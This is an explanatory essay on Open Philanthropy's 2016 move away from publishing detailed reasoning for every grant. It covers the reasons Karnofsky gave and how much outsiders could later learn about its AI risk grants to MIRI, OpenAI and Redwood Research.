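# Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to publish less of its reasoning

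## What did Open Philanthropy publish before 2016, and why?

On 16 September 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, announced that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant it made. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, explained the change in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). In April that year, his *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016) had named AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause catastrophic harm, as a major priority, so the organisation began to explain less just as it was building up its work in that area.

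### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. GiveWell studies charities and recommends a few to the public, strongly preferring programmes backed by good evidence. It tracked about $9.6 million in donations made on its advice in 2012 (Muehlhauser 2013, *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*). In September 2011 it started a side project, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any field. GiveWell gave the project about a quarter of its research time, and donors committed at least $1 million in advance (Karnofsky 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs*).

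Most of the money soon came from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna had left a job at the *Wall Street Journal* to work on giving full time, and Moskovitz was a co-founder of Facebook. They created the foundation Good Ventures in May 2011. *Good Ventures* (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015) records that Tuna made transparency and sharing knowledge core parts of the foundation, so both the funder and the adviser wanted openness. Tuna had joined GiveWell's board before Labs existed. GiveWell wrote in 2017 that Good Ventures had always paid most of the project's running costs and funded most of the giving the project identified.

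In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about its own work. At that point the project was still only a brand, and its staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. It legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, when 15 employees moved to a new company that had bought the project's assets for $2.65 million. The September 2016 announcement therefore came from inside GiveWell, which was known for publishing its reasoning in full.

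### Whom the reasoning was for

Someone who gives a few hundred dollars to a malaria charity because GiveWell recommends it can't question the analyst, so unless the reasoning is online, they have to take the recommendation on trust. GiveWell (2011) wanted readers of the Labs research to be able to judge its thinking "with as little need as possible to have trust in us". It has kept to this for its own recommendations. Under *Our Approach to Transparency*, a policy last updated in 2024, GiveWell still expects to publish a page for every grant it recommends.

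A couple who pay for the research have little need of a public page to check it. Tuna worked alongside the staff and sat on the board, and could ask why a grant looked good before any money moved. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that Open Philanthropy had aimed from the beginning at "a few major philanthropists rather than many individual donors".

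For a board meeting in August 2012, GiveWell prepared a paper on whether it should become more like a foundation, and which donors it should favour if it had to choose: "retail donors", who could give up to $250,000 a year, or "major funders", who could give more. GiveWell planned to keep publishing the full details of its analysis whichever group it favoured, because doing so was among the practices that "relate to transparency in general, not retail donors specifically". It also thought transparency would still set it apart from the Gates and Hewlett foundations once it started to make riskier, less proven recommendations. The board agreed that GiveWell would not become a consultant to Good Ventures or any other major funder. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the team as working for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

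Karnofsky also thought that writing helped GiveWell's own staff. He told Muehlhauser in 2013 that writing took up a large part of GiveWell's research time, "maybe half", and that in some sense GiveWell could learn twice as much if it felt no need to share what it learned. But he would want to spend almost as much time writing even if GiveWell controlled all the money itself and no outsider could read the results. Staff used to wait until research felt finished before writing it up, and then found that writing made them rethink their conclusions and reopen the investigation. New employees could also learn from old write-ups. This is a good argument for writing but a weaker one for publishing, since a careful internal memo might bring much of the same benefit.

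### The 2007 attack and what lay behind it

Karnofsky made the argument for publishing most bluntly in December 2007, GiveWell's first year. He wrote in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* that when he looked at large foundations making multimillion-dollar decisions while keeping their data and reasoning confidential, he saw "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He thought that deciding where to give was too hard and involved too many judgment calls for anyone to get right alone, and that even Bill Gates was bound to benefit from more outside perspectives.

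Readers objected straight away. One pointed out that Gates already had advisory boards, expert staff and conversations with many people. Another predicted that a rich foundation that invited comment from everybody would get so much fraud and bad advice that sorting through it might not be worth the effort. Karnofsky conceded in the comments that Gates was a bad example and that he had overstated how much foundations lost by missing out on feedback. Secrecy also bothered him because it denied individual donors information they could use.

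Nearly ten years later, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky (2017) tried to reconstruct what he had believed, though he cautioned that it was hard to say exactly after so long. One assumption was that knowledge and insight on any topic are widely spread and nobody can predict who will have something useful to add, so the best way to reach the truth is to share one's views as widely and in as much detail as possible. The other was that foundations risk little by speaking openly, because they do not answer to the public at large. He had attributed their silence to fear of embarrassment and bad press, or to habits picked up from companies and government agencies, which have more to lose.

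If both assumptions hold, publishing nearly everything is an easy choice, because it has few downsides and any reader might catch a mistake. Both are empirical claims, and an organisation that published its reasoning for years would learn something about each. Karnofsky stated the assumptions while explaining why he had come to see fewer benefits and more drawbacks in public discussion.

### What went online

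In its 2011 plan for GiveWell Labs, GiveWell promised to publish the values and beliefs that guided its choice of areas, its sources of ideas, a full list of the proposals it considered, and full details of the information it collected on those it investigated in depth. It would hold back confidential material but try to get clearance to publish anything important. It did not promise a detailed review of every idea, and it warned readers to expect guesses and shortcuts.

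Once Open Philanthropy was making grants, its main publication was the writeup, a public page explaining why it had made a particular grant. Before September 2016, it published an in-depth writeup of most grants by default. When it chose not to, it linked to a standing page that gave two reasons for writing very little. Sometimes a short entry saved staff time without much harm to the larger purpose. In other cases there was an obstacle to writing more, such as a grantee who was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy would want to say. Staff also wanted the page so that they could skip a writeup "without it standing out as extremely unusual".

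Before the change, Open Philanthropy's staff had conversations or read short documents, then wrote and published their own summary, including the risks they saw. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, written before the change, Toner presented this as a reversal of ordinary practice, in which applicants spend long hours tailoring proposals to different foundations. Early in each investigation, staff asked how the grantee felt about sharing information publicly.

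A $1,186,000 grant from 2015 illustrates how much an outsider could learn about an AI risk grant under this system. The recipient was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation that was holding the field's first formal competition for research grants, with money from Elon Musk. In its writeup, Open Philanthropy named the people who had reviewed the first-round applications, its programme officer Howie Lempel and a technical adviser, Dario Amodei. It argued that the competition would almost certainly not have funded the extra projects without this grant, but admitted that some might have found money elsewhere. Staff wrote that they had found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had led them to expect, and that an organisation asking for money has a reason to present its competition favourably. They also recorded a mistake of their own, a misunderstanding about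 the timing of the press release. FLI staff reviewed the page before publication, so the published criticisms are those that remained after that review.

The second large body of material was conversation notes, which were published summaries of talks with experts and others. These mattered more to Labs than to GiveWell's older work. Karnofsky told Muehlhauser that the Labs team was learning more from conversations than from studies, and that the volume of notes had "increased dramatically" as a result. In 2025, a Coefficient Giving communications director who had joined in 2024 said the organisation once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. That account is probably a little generous. Toner wrote at the time only that staff published notes "as much as possible", and the notes from their conversations with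 applicants and AI researchers about the FLI grant were not available.

The Fund for Shared Insight, a group of funders trying to improve philanthropy, also supported this openness, giving GiveWell a grant to promote it among foundations through the project. Eliza Scheffler, a GiveWell analyst, told Camarena in *Transparency Chat* that the project would keep publishing its research, summaries of its conversations, and reports on its grants with detailed follow-up. She considered future foundations a major part of the audience.

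Open Philanthropy struggled to publish its work promptly. Earlier in 2015 it had admitted that public content was "running well behind our private investigations", and in September *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky, 2015) reported that many writeups were still in progress. By April 2016, before it gave up its default of publishing, the organisation had largely caught up on grants. Some investigations of whole causes had never been published, but Karnofsky reported that grant writeups were now coming out fairly consistently, a few months after each grant.

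### Challenges of Transparency

The fullest account of the drawbacks of this openness is the September 2014 post *Challenges of Transparency*, published two years before the change. In it, Open Philanthropy said it was as committed to transparency as ever, and explained why it was no longer puzzled that so few foundations were similarly open.

One difficulty was protecting the organisation's reputation. Even close readers did not check every footnote and relied on a general sense that anything under the GiveWell name was thorough, so a careless page could damage trust in all the others. But decisions about giving always involve guesswork, and it is hard to publish guesswork and still look credible. One funder had told the organisation that he or she kept quiet because the reasoning behind the grants was not up to academic standards. Staff dealt with this partly through wording, using phrases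 like "we would guess that" to separate a hunch from a finding. They also put most public pages, though generally not blog posts, through a "vet", in which a colleague who had not worked on the page checked that each statement had proper support.

The second difficulty was that an honest account of a disappointing grant is also a public criticism of the grantee, and good organisations might avoid a funder who exposed them to that. So staff sent prospective grantees examples of writeups about others, and often tried to agree on a first writeup before going ahead. Grantees could comment on drafts, which sometimes led to weeks or months of negotiation. They could also withdraw non-public information at any time, including the fact that they had taken part. A charity being considered for GiveWell's top list could often leave the process even after seeing a draft review, and GiveWell would then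 publish a page saying only that the charity had declined to participate. Open Philanthropy was also generally hesitant to publish anything that made a grantee highly uncomfortable.

These rules probably made the practice possible, but they also left gaps in the public record, even at its fullest. A reader who saw that a charity had "declined to participate" could not tell whether it had dropped out in the first week or after reading an unfavourable draft.

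The third problem was that hardly anyone else did this. People understood when staff asked for a budget or a project plan, but they were surprised or wary when staff brought up transparency, and senior staff on both sides had to talk it through. Open Philanthropy believed it could be just as open with far less effort if its practices were even moderately common. It was already working on a formal process for settling these questions with grantees in advance, drawing on an agreement it had negotiated with The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American non-profit.

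In 2007, Karnofsky had attributed foundations' secrecy to arrogance. Together, the three problems suggested instead that foundations said little to avoid a large expense.

Open Philanthropy still judged publishing worthwhile. Much of the time spent writing went into checking its own thinking, and grantees who read drafts often corrected it on key points, which they could not have done with an internal memo. Publishing also supported its credibility. The organisation doubted that any reader checked most of its claims, but readers could click through to the evidence for any claim that looked wrong, and people who never checked anything could rely on the endorsement of those who did. Finally, new donors had trouble learning how to give well because so little had been published on the subject, and each writeup gave them more to read.

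Open Philanthropy's commitment to transparency was conditional. It did not think every philanthropic organisation should put as much effort into transparency as it did, and it called transparency "a costly but essential goal" for the time being. Its ultimate goal was to do as much good as possible, and it would seriously consider "dropping the emphasis on transparency" if it came to believe that doing so would do more good.

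## What did the September 2016 post change, and what reasons did it give?

Open Philanthropy gave up the goal of explaining itself so fully that outsiders could understand and criticise the reasoning behind every decision. Karnofsky called this near-comprehensive information sharing. Open Philanthropy still believed that philanthropists should discuss their research, reasoning, results and mistakes in public so that others can learn from them. Karnofsky began the post by separating these two ideas, which he thought people had confused, "including in our own heads".

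He thought the goal still suited GiveWell, which cites its openness as a key reason for the public to follow its recommendations. Open Philanthropy's mission was to give as effectively as possible and to share its findings so that anyone could build on them. A foundation that wants to learn how Open Philanthropy chooses grants may need only some good examples and an account of the method. Open Philanthropy would therefore share far more than other funders did, without trying to cover everything.

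This distinction means that a grant without a public explanation no longer counts as a failure, but it doesn't settle how much to publish. Karnofsky decided that by weighing the drawbacks of publishing against the benefits, and he argued that over the previous couple of years the drawbacks had grown and the benefits had shrunk.

Open Philanthropy also changed its vocabulary. Karnofsky preferred "openness" and "information sharing" to "transparency", which he thought had "too strong a connotation of comprehensiveness", and he planned to revise the website to match. Open Philanthropy added a notice about the new policy to its standing page on grants without writeups, but left in a passage about how philanthropy could do more good "by becoming more transparent". The *Transparency* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, uses "reasoning transparency" to mean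 writing that helps readers judge how far to change their minds. Open Philanthropy continued to value this kind of writing.

### Reasoning that was hard to explain

Open Philanthropy had hired specialists and come to rely on outside experts, including technical advisers on AI. As a result, Karnofsky wrote, there was a rapidly growing gap between the reasons staff had for their beliefs and the reasons they could share publicly without enormous effort. He gave the example of two blog posts from earlier in 2016 arguing that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist. He spent more than 70 hours writing and revising them, and many other people also put in time. He still considered them a broad outline, with far less justification than GiveWell gives for its top charities.

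One of the two posts, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), shows why the case was so hard to make. Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He told readers which parts of his argument they could check. Anyone could look up the expert surveys and the trends in computing power, but he didn't think these were enough to support his estimate. Readers with technical knowledge could verify his summary of recent progress in deep learning, the method behind most of the field's advances at the time.

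Karnofsky gave much more weight to discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they were writing a document on the main kinds of reasoning that AI systems could not yet reproduce. Together, their subjective views implied a probability of at least 10%. The document was unpublished, and the six researchers would decide whether to release it. Even with a copy, an outsider would have struggled to tell whether they had picked the right problems or judged their difficulty well. Karnofsky relied on his trust in the advisers, who were close friends. He could think of no way for a reader to reach the same view except by building similar relationships or becoming a technical expert.

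Another 70 hours of writing would not have fixed that. GiveWell mostly avoids the problem by looking for funding opportunities that it can defend with public, verifiable information. Open Philanthropy had dropped this requirement in order to consider riskier grants with larger possible payoffs. GiveWell also holds that any good giving decision involves intuition and judgment calls, and it publishes those for others to criticise. In the AI case, however, much of the evidence behind Open Philanthropy's judgment was private.

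Even senior staff did not need to be convinced of every grant. In February 2016, Toner explained that Open Philanthropy kept the number of decision-makers small so that it could make more sophisticated grants than if many people had to understand each case. By March 2017, a formal rule required senior staff to understand and support the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. For most of the rest, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to 10% could go ahead without meeting either standard, subject to some basic checks. Fully explaining some grants in public would therefore have required more than Open Philanthropy asked for when approving them.

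Karnofsky argued that this difficulty also made publishing less useful, because readers who have seen only part of an argument struggle to find its mistakes. He reported that general readers sent few helpful reactions or criticisms, and that most of Open Philanthropy's critical feedback came from the communities that knew each subject best. He gave no figures for this feedback, so readers could not check these claims from the post.

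The 70-hour example is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Those hours went into defending a whole field of giving, and Open Philanthropy intended to keep writing such defenses. A writeup of a single AI risk grant could have linked to the two posts and explained only why this recipient deserved this amount. The example does show that a general reader could have examined little of the underlying case, however many grant pages Open Philanthropy published.

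In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the other of the two posts, Karnofsky had acknowledged a danger in relying on experts. He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber" that reinforced the organisation's belief in the cause. To counter this, staff had asked 35 AI researchers whom they did not already know well for conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 of these conversations took place. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, though many had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people whom staff expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. Because the conversations were confidential, Karnofsky could describe the range of opinion but not say who had objected to what.

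### The risks of controversy

Open Philanthropy had also moved into contested areas, where Karnofsky thought publishing could damage the work. In policy, a detailed account of a grantee's plans might help opponents anticipate the grantee's next move. Opponents might also harass staff. Many outsiders might misread Open Philanthropy's thinking, making the organization a less attractive employer, funder or partner.

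The post spelled out only one concern about AI, which was that Open Philanthropy would be misread. Some people might see it as alarmist and hostile to technology, while others might see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident. Karnofsky did not mention rivals exploiting information about AI risk grants, or harassment over those grants. He thought the organisation had largely managed the risk of being misread so far, though this had taken a lot of time and care over its public statements.

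Karnofsky had explained in May how a misreading could do wider harm. Drawing attention to AI risk might encourage crude or inaccurate media coverage, and he believed it already had to some degree. Such coverage could lead governments to regulate too early or in counterproductive ways. AI researchers who opposed that regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. Open Philanthropy wanted these researchers to guide its grants and work on the problem, so bad publicity could deprive it of the expert criticism that it now valued more than public comments.

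The two May posts were part of a communications strategy for AI risk, and some of the 70 hours probably went into avoiding these misreadings. This makes it hard to separate the effort due to the subject's complexity from the effort due to the controversy around it. Someone writing about the chance of catastrophe has to be accurate and also consider how a journalist or a sceptical researcher will take each sentence.

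The argument from controversy applies to some grants more than others. A page about a small academic grant may give opponents nothing to use, while naming a campaign group as a grantee can reveal a funder's tactics even without an explanation. The argument is therefore a better reason to drop a universal rule and decide case by case than to publish fewer explanations across the board.

### Separate documents for staff and the public

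The last reason was administrative. Programme officers, the specialists who find and recommend grants, used to write one document that made the case to colleagues and explained the grant to the public. By September 2016 they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff produced the public page. Karnofsky judged this more efficient overall, because programme officers could spend more time on their main job. But each public page now needed extra staff time and no longer served as the organisation's own record of its thinking.

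In 2014, one of Open Philanthropy's arguments for publishing was that writing for the public helped staff check their own thinking. That argument was weaker now that internal documents could serve the same purpose. By March 2017, staff had a formal template for these documents.

Open Philanthropy had chosen this division of labour, so it was partly responsible for the extra effort each page took. The old system had less visible drawbacks. A programme officer writing one document for both colleagues and the public must leave out or soften some points and explain others at length, and nobody records the hours this takes as time spent on openness.

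Staff time was also scarce in 2016 for reasons the post did not mention. Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants that year, up from under $20 million in 2015, and did little hiring, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. In April, Karnofsky had warned that moving his own time and his colleague Nick Beckstead's to AI risk would leave less capacity for other work, including improving how the organisation produced writeups, but he accepted that trade-off for the year. The growth in giving may well have made it harder to keep publishing a page for every grant, but Karnofsky did not give it as a reason for the change.

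### The new rules

Karnofsky thought the most important remaining benefit of openness was that people could understand the "big picture" of how Open Philanthropy reasoned and why it had made its major choices. Readers could then decide whether they found that style of reasoning convincing, and other philanthropists might pick up ideas. He believed Open Philanthropy could keep essentially all of this benefit without explaining each grant.

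| Material | Practice from September 2016 |
|---|---|
| Detailed grant writeups | No longer automatic. Staff planned to write about many grants, favouring those that best represented their thinking or seemed interesting or helpful to discuss. |
| Grants database | Continued. A grant without a writeup would usually still appear with its date, amount, recipient and a link to its focus area. |
| Basic details of sensitive grants | Staff could delay publishing even these. Karnofsky expected such cases to be rare. |
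| Conversation notes | Discretionary. Staff would publish notes that seemed interesting or helpful, if the other person was comfortable with it. |
| Focus area pages, annual reviews, and blog posts on major changes in thinking | Continued. |
| Further information | Staff could share it privately with particular people whom they trusted to keep it confidential. |

Karnofsky wrote that the post mainly marked a "conceptual change" that had happened gradually over several years, and he called the accompanying actions "relatively minor" for the time being. How minor they were depends partly on how much Open Philanthropy had been publishing before. Karnofsky wrote that it had stopped writing in detail about "every grant", but Open Philanthropy stated on its standing page that it had previously done so for "most grants". The standing page is probably more accurate, since it existed to explain the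 exceptions. Open Philanthropy also promised detailed writeups of only "some" future grants on that page, while Karnofsky had promised "many".

On either account, Open Philanthropy no longer published its reasoning for grants by default, and a database entry with no explanation was now normal. Readers could not tell whether the explanation was missing because the grant was routine, because the reasoning was too complicated to explain, or because explaining it would cause trouble. Karnofsky also set no minimum number or share of grants that staff would write about, so outsiders could not easily tell whether Open Philanthropy was keeping its promise.

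A March 2017 update to Toner's page gave a slightly different version of the policy. "Almost all" grants would appear in the database, and staff would be more likely to write in detail about larger grants and those they expected to be more controversial or more interesting to readers. Controversy could thus be a reason to explain a grant as well as a reason to hold back. The two are compatible if staff put more work into explaining a controversial grant once they have decided how to talk about it, but an outsider could not predict whether staff would explain a particular grant or hold back.

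The rule on conversation notes mattered especially for AI. Karnofsky noted that programme officers tended not to publish notes from conversations with close contacts, which were sometimes sensitive and usually depended on a lot of shared background. Staff were more likely to publish notes when they had held a few conversations to look into a specific question. Karnofsky's view of AI timelines relied heavily on long conversations with close contacts, so the conversations that had influenced him most were among the least likely to be published.

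Karnofsky gave three examples of when even a grant's date, amount and recipient might be sensitive. They could reveal tactics on a contested issue, expose staff to harassment, or create a serious risk of misinterpretation when the grant would be difficult and slow to explain properly. His description of AI risk suggests that a grant in that field could easily fit the third example. Staff would generally withhold such an entry from the database "until and unless" they had settled on a good way to communicate about the grant. There was no deadline for this, so some entries might never appear. The database also excluded some giving by design, such as grants that staff had advised Good Ventures on but that fell outside Open Philanthropy's focus areas.

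## What could outsiders learn about AI risk grants afterwards?

Outsiders could still learn a great deal about some AI risk grants but almost nothing about others. An outsider judging a grant would want to know why staff recommended it, what doubts they had, whether any had personal ties to the recipient, and how they would later decide whether it had worked. Open Philanthropy answered most of these questions for two early grants, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI, but none of them for a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research in 2022.

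### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that does mathematical research meant to make advanced AI safer. MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy on 6 September 2016, ten days before Karnofsky's post. Open Philanthropy began its writeup by explaining why it had decided to write at some length, which it would not have needed to do under its old default. It said that people found MIRI hard to assess and that donors would want a frank opinion.

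Staff investigated this grant unusually thoroughly. They asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, had their technical advisers review them, and commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Staff thought that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its main agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research they might fund. They compared the reviewed work to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

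Readers could check some of this because Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of three papers without the reviewers' names, and three of its four advisers let it publish their reviews anonymously too. It also linked to MIRI's comments. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress, so readers could see why the poor reviews might be weaker evidence than they seemed.

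Staff also explained the size of the grant. They thought they could have defended anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose a figure that would signal their attitude to MIRI. In MIRI's favour, they said that they might have misjudged its research, which few people were qualified to assess, and that it had described the problem of giving AI systems the right values when hardly anyone else was working on it. Besides their doubts about the research, they thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject. They planned a fuller reassessment after two years and listed the kinds of progress that would justify more money. The main omission was the detailed reasoning behind their low opinion of the research agenda, which they planned to add later.

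This level of detail made the next decision easier to question. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) mentioned the earlier reservations, so readers could weigh the increase against them. When a committee recommended another $2.65 million in 2019, Open Philanthropy referred readers to its longer past writeups for the basic pros and cons, so even a short page could tell them a lot.

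### The OpenAI board seat

In March 2017, six months after the policy changed, Open Philanthropy (2017) published a long writeup of a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy would pay the money over three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. Staff wrote about the grant largely because of its size and unusual structure.

Open Philanthropy's staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, they thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for safety research. The staff also recorded a past disagreement over OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might make the risks worse. They no longer knew of any clear disagreement but would not be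 surprised by new ones.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on one fairly narrow question, why its grant to OpenAI was so much larger than others in the field. Staff still offered five partial reasons, including that OpenAI had plenty of other money, so Open Philanthropy would not be paying for too much of its budget.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties in two sentences. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A reader could compare this with an earlier passage in which staff named OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the best organisations to work with closely, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those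 advisers worked for OpenAI, which could have biased the judgement but does not make it wrong. Open Philanthropy did not explain what it had done, if anything, to keep these ties from affecting the decision.

Critics soon used what Open Philanthropy had published. In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the grant to OpenAI had made the problem worse. If OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a second strong laboratory would push DeepMind into a race and leave both less time for safety. If it did not, OpenAI would draw attention and talent away from people working on the real problem. Hoffman pointed out that the grant was larger than the recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and two university centres combined, a comparison that required only the grants database.

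Hoffman's other argument, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), depended on Open Philanthropy's writeup of the grant. He reasoned that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI would eventually have, so OpenAI must have wanted something else, probably a public endorsement from a funder that cared about AI safety. A commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy might simply have had $30 million to spend on AI and found nobody else who could use it. Hoffman answered by quoting the writeup, in which staff had based their case for the grant on the partnership. He thought that if the commenter was right, Open Philanthropy had misled its readers about its reasons. Others proposed secret plans, but he would consider only the explanations that Open Philanthropy had given.

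The endorsement theory went well beyond the published reasons. The same commenter asked for evidence that a well-funded laboratory with famous founders needed Open Philanthropy's approval. Hoffman told another reader he was worried that future donors would take the grant as a recommendation. Neither of his posts relied on the household or family ties.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work with organisations explicitly trying to build transformative AI, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. A reader of Hoffman's first post used the writeup to challenge this, quoting the stated aims of AI groups at Facebook, Google and Microsoft and arguing that only a "painfully contorted" reading of the criterion could exclude them. Karnofsky had complained that general readers sent few helpful criticisms. This criticism was specific and easy to check, though it is unclear whether anyone at Open Philanthropy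 saw it.

Open Philanthropy planned to review its partnership with OpenAI informally each year and in more depth after three years. It listed the questions it would ask, such as whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. It did not promise to publish the answers, and it is unclear whether it ever published a review. Karnofsky discussed the grant in a 2023 podcast interview. He rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force, though he called the matter highly debatable, and he stressed that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The interview gave outsiders his overall opinion but did not review the grant against the questions Open Philanthropy had listed in 2017.

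### Redwood Research and the one-paragraph writeup

In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. The grant was more than 20 times the size of the 2016 grant to MIRI. In a three-sentence writeup, Open Philanthropy gave the amount and purpose, briefly described Redwood, and noted that the grant followed earlier support and fell within its work on AI risk.

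Readers could not learn from this page what staff thought of Redwood's research or what might have persuaded them to stop funding it. They also could not tell whether staff had no relevant ties to Redwood or had ties but did not list them. Open Philanthropy's earlier pages on Redwood were about as brief. One from 2021 covered four grants totalling $9.42 million, and one from 2023 covered another $5.3 million. Open Philanthropy had published detailed pages about MIRI before the short one in 2019, but the three Redwood pages, which cover $25.4 million in total, contain no comparable explanation.

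Open Philanthropy had once explained much smaller grants. *Future of Life Institute General Support* gave reasons for a $100,000 grant and discussed reservations about the institute's plans.

Redwood's page was typical of large grants by early 2024. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants...*, examined the largest grant in each of the 30 areas Open Philanthropy used to sort its grants. He counted the paragraphs on each page as of 17 February, excluding headings and standard lines such as the investigator's name or mentions of earlier support. By this method, only two of the three sentences about Redwood would count. Of the 30 pages, 23 had only one paragraph of main text. The pages averaged 2.5 paragraphs, and the grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars.

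The mean is misleading because a few pages were much longer than the rest. If 23 pages had one paragraph each, the other seven averaged more than seven paragraphs. Open Philanthropy was still explaining a few grants at some length, as it had promised in 2016. But in 2017 it had also said it would be more likely to write in detail about larger grants, and these were the largest in each area.

Grilo's count, which set off a long argument on the EA Forum, covers every cause Open Philanthropy funded, so it cannot show whether AI risk grants received less explanation than the rest. He did not count pages from before September 2016, which leaves no baseline for measuring a decline. A frank list of doubts also counts the same as a description of the grantee's website if both run to the same number of paragraphs. Grilo also compared Open Philanthropy with other funders in effective altruism and found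 that several wrote about as much or less.

### Reports on AI and a rejected applicant

Open Philanthropy published far more about AI in general than appears on its grant pages. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, released a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train it, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone might be able to afford that much. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith split the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity into separate premises and gave each a probability. In 2023 Tom Davidson modelled how quickly AI might go from being able to do a fifth of human mental work to all of it.

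These reports published the kind of reasoning that Karnofsky had found hard to share in 2016. A reader who disagreed with Cotra could change one of her assumptions and see how the forecast changed. By 2023, outsiders probably had more to examine on the case for AI risk as a cause than they ever had under the old policy. But nobody could work out from a forecast of AI progress why Redwood should receive $10.7 million, or why another organisation should receive nothing.

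In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the full email in which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund it. Staff praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and did not think its lobbying record was strong enough. They also said they set an especially high bar for groups of its legal type, because less favourable tax treatment made donations to them scarce.

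He complained that the email contained no scores or benchmarks, so he could not tell how far his group had fallen short or what would have been enough. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for its AI governance grants. It considered an applicant's theory of how its work would lead to change, its track record, its strategic judgement, its awareness of risks, and the cost-effectiveness and scale of the proposal. But it weighed these "holistically", and the email did not address each one. He wanted funders to use written scoring systems, like those he had used when helping to allocate public money for homelessness services.

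He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but he published the email, so readers can judge it for themselves. It contains more reasoning about a refusal than Open Philanthropy's page on Redwood contains about a $10.7 million grant. The 2016 policy concerned what staff told the public, not feedback to applicants, so the email is not direct evidence about it. But the email shows how little of the selection process anyone could reconstruct from a list of successful grants.

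### From the grants database to fund pages

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, its communications director explained the loss of openness by saying that, as the organisation grew, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well". Coefficient Giving still valued openness and sharing its reasoning, but no longer as "the centerpiece of our identity". It also stopped using a central grants database. Each fund, the new name for a programme, now has its own page with "featured grants".

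The word "featured" suggests a small selection, but the new pages list many grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders published online in summer 2026, counted 226 AI safety grants from 2025, worth about $400 million, on the pages of two funds. The *Bulletin* could not determine how much Coefficient Giving had given in unlisted grants. The old database was not guaranteed to be complete either, but the word "featured" makes a missing grant harder to interpret, because staff may have left it out as too sensitive or simply as uninteresting.

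Some old pages have also become harder to find. *Open Philanthropy*, an entry in the online reference work Longterm Wiki, records that the address of MIRI's 2019 grant page now leads to the general page about funds. This is awkward because later writeups in the series referred readers to earlier ones.

Outside totals are also rough. Coefficient Giving put its own 2025 commitments at $351 million, about $50 million below the Bulletin's figure. The two figures may cover different work, since Coefficient Giving was counting technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", and did not mention policy.

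Political opponents have used even broader totals. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimated that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Such an estimate requires only names and amounts, so publishing fewer explanations would not have prevented it, but may have left readers with less information to weigh against it.

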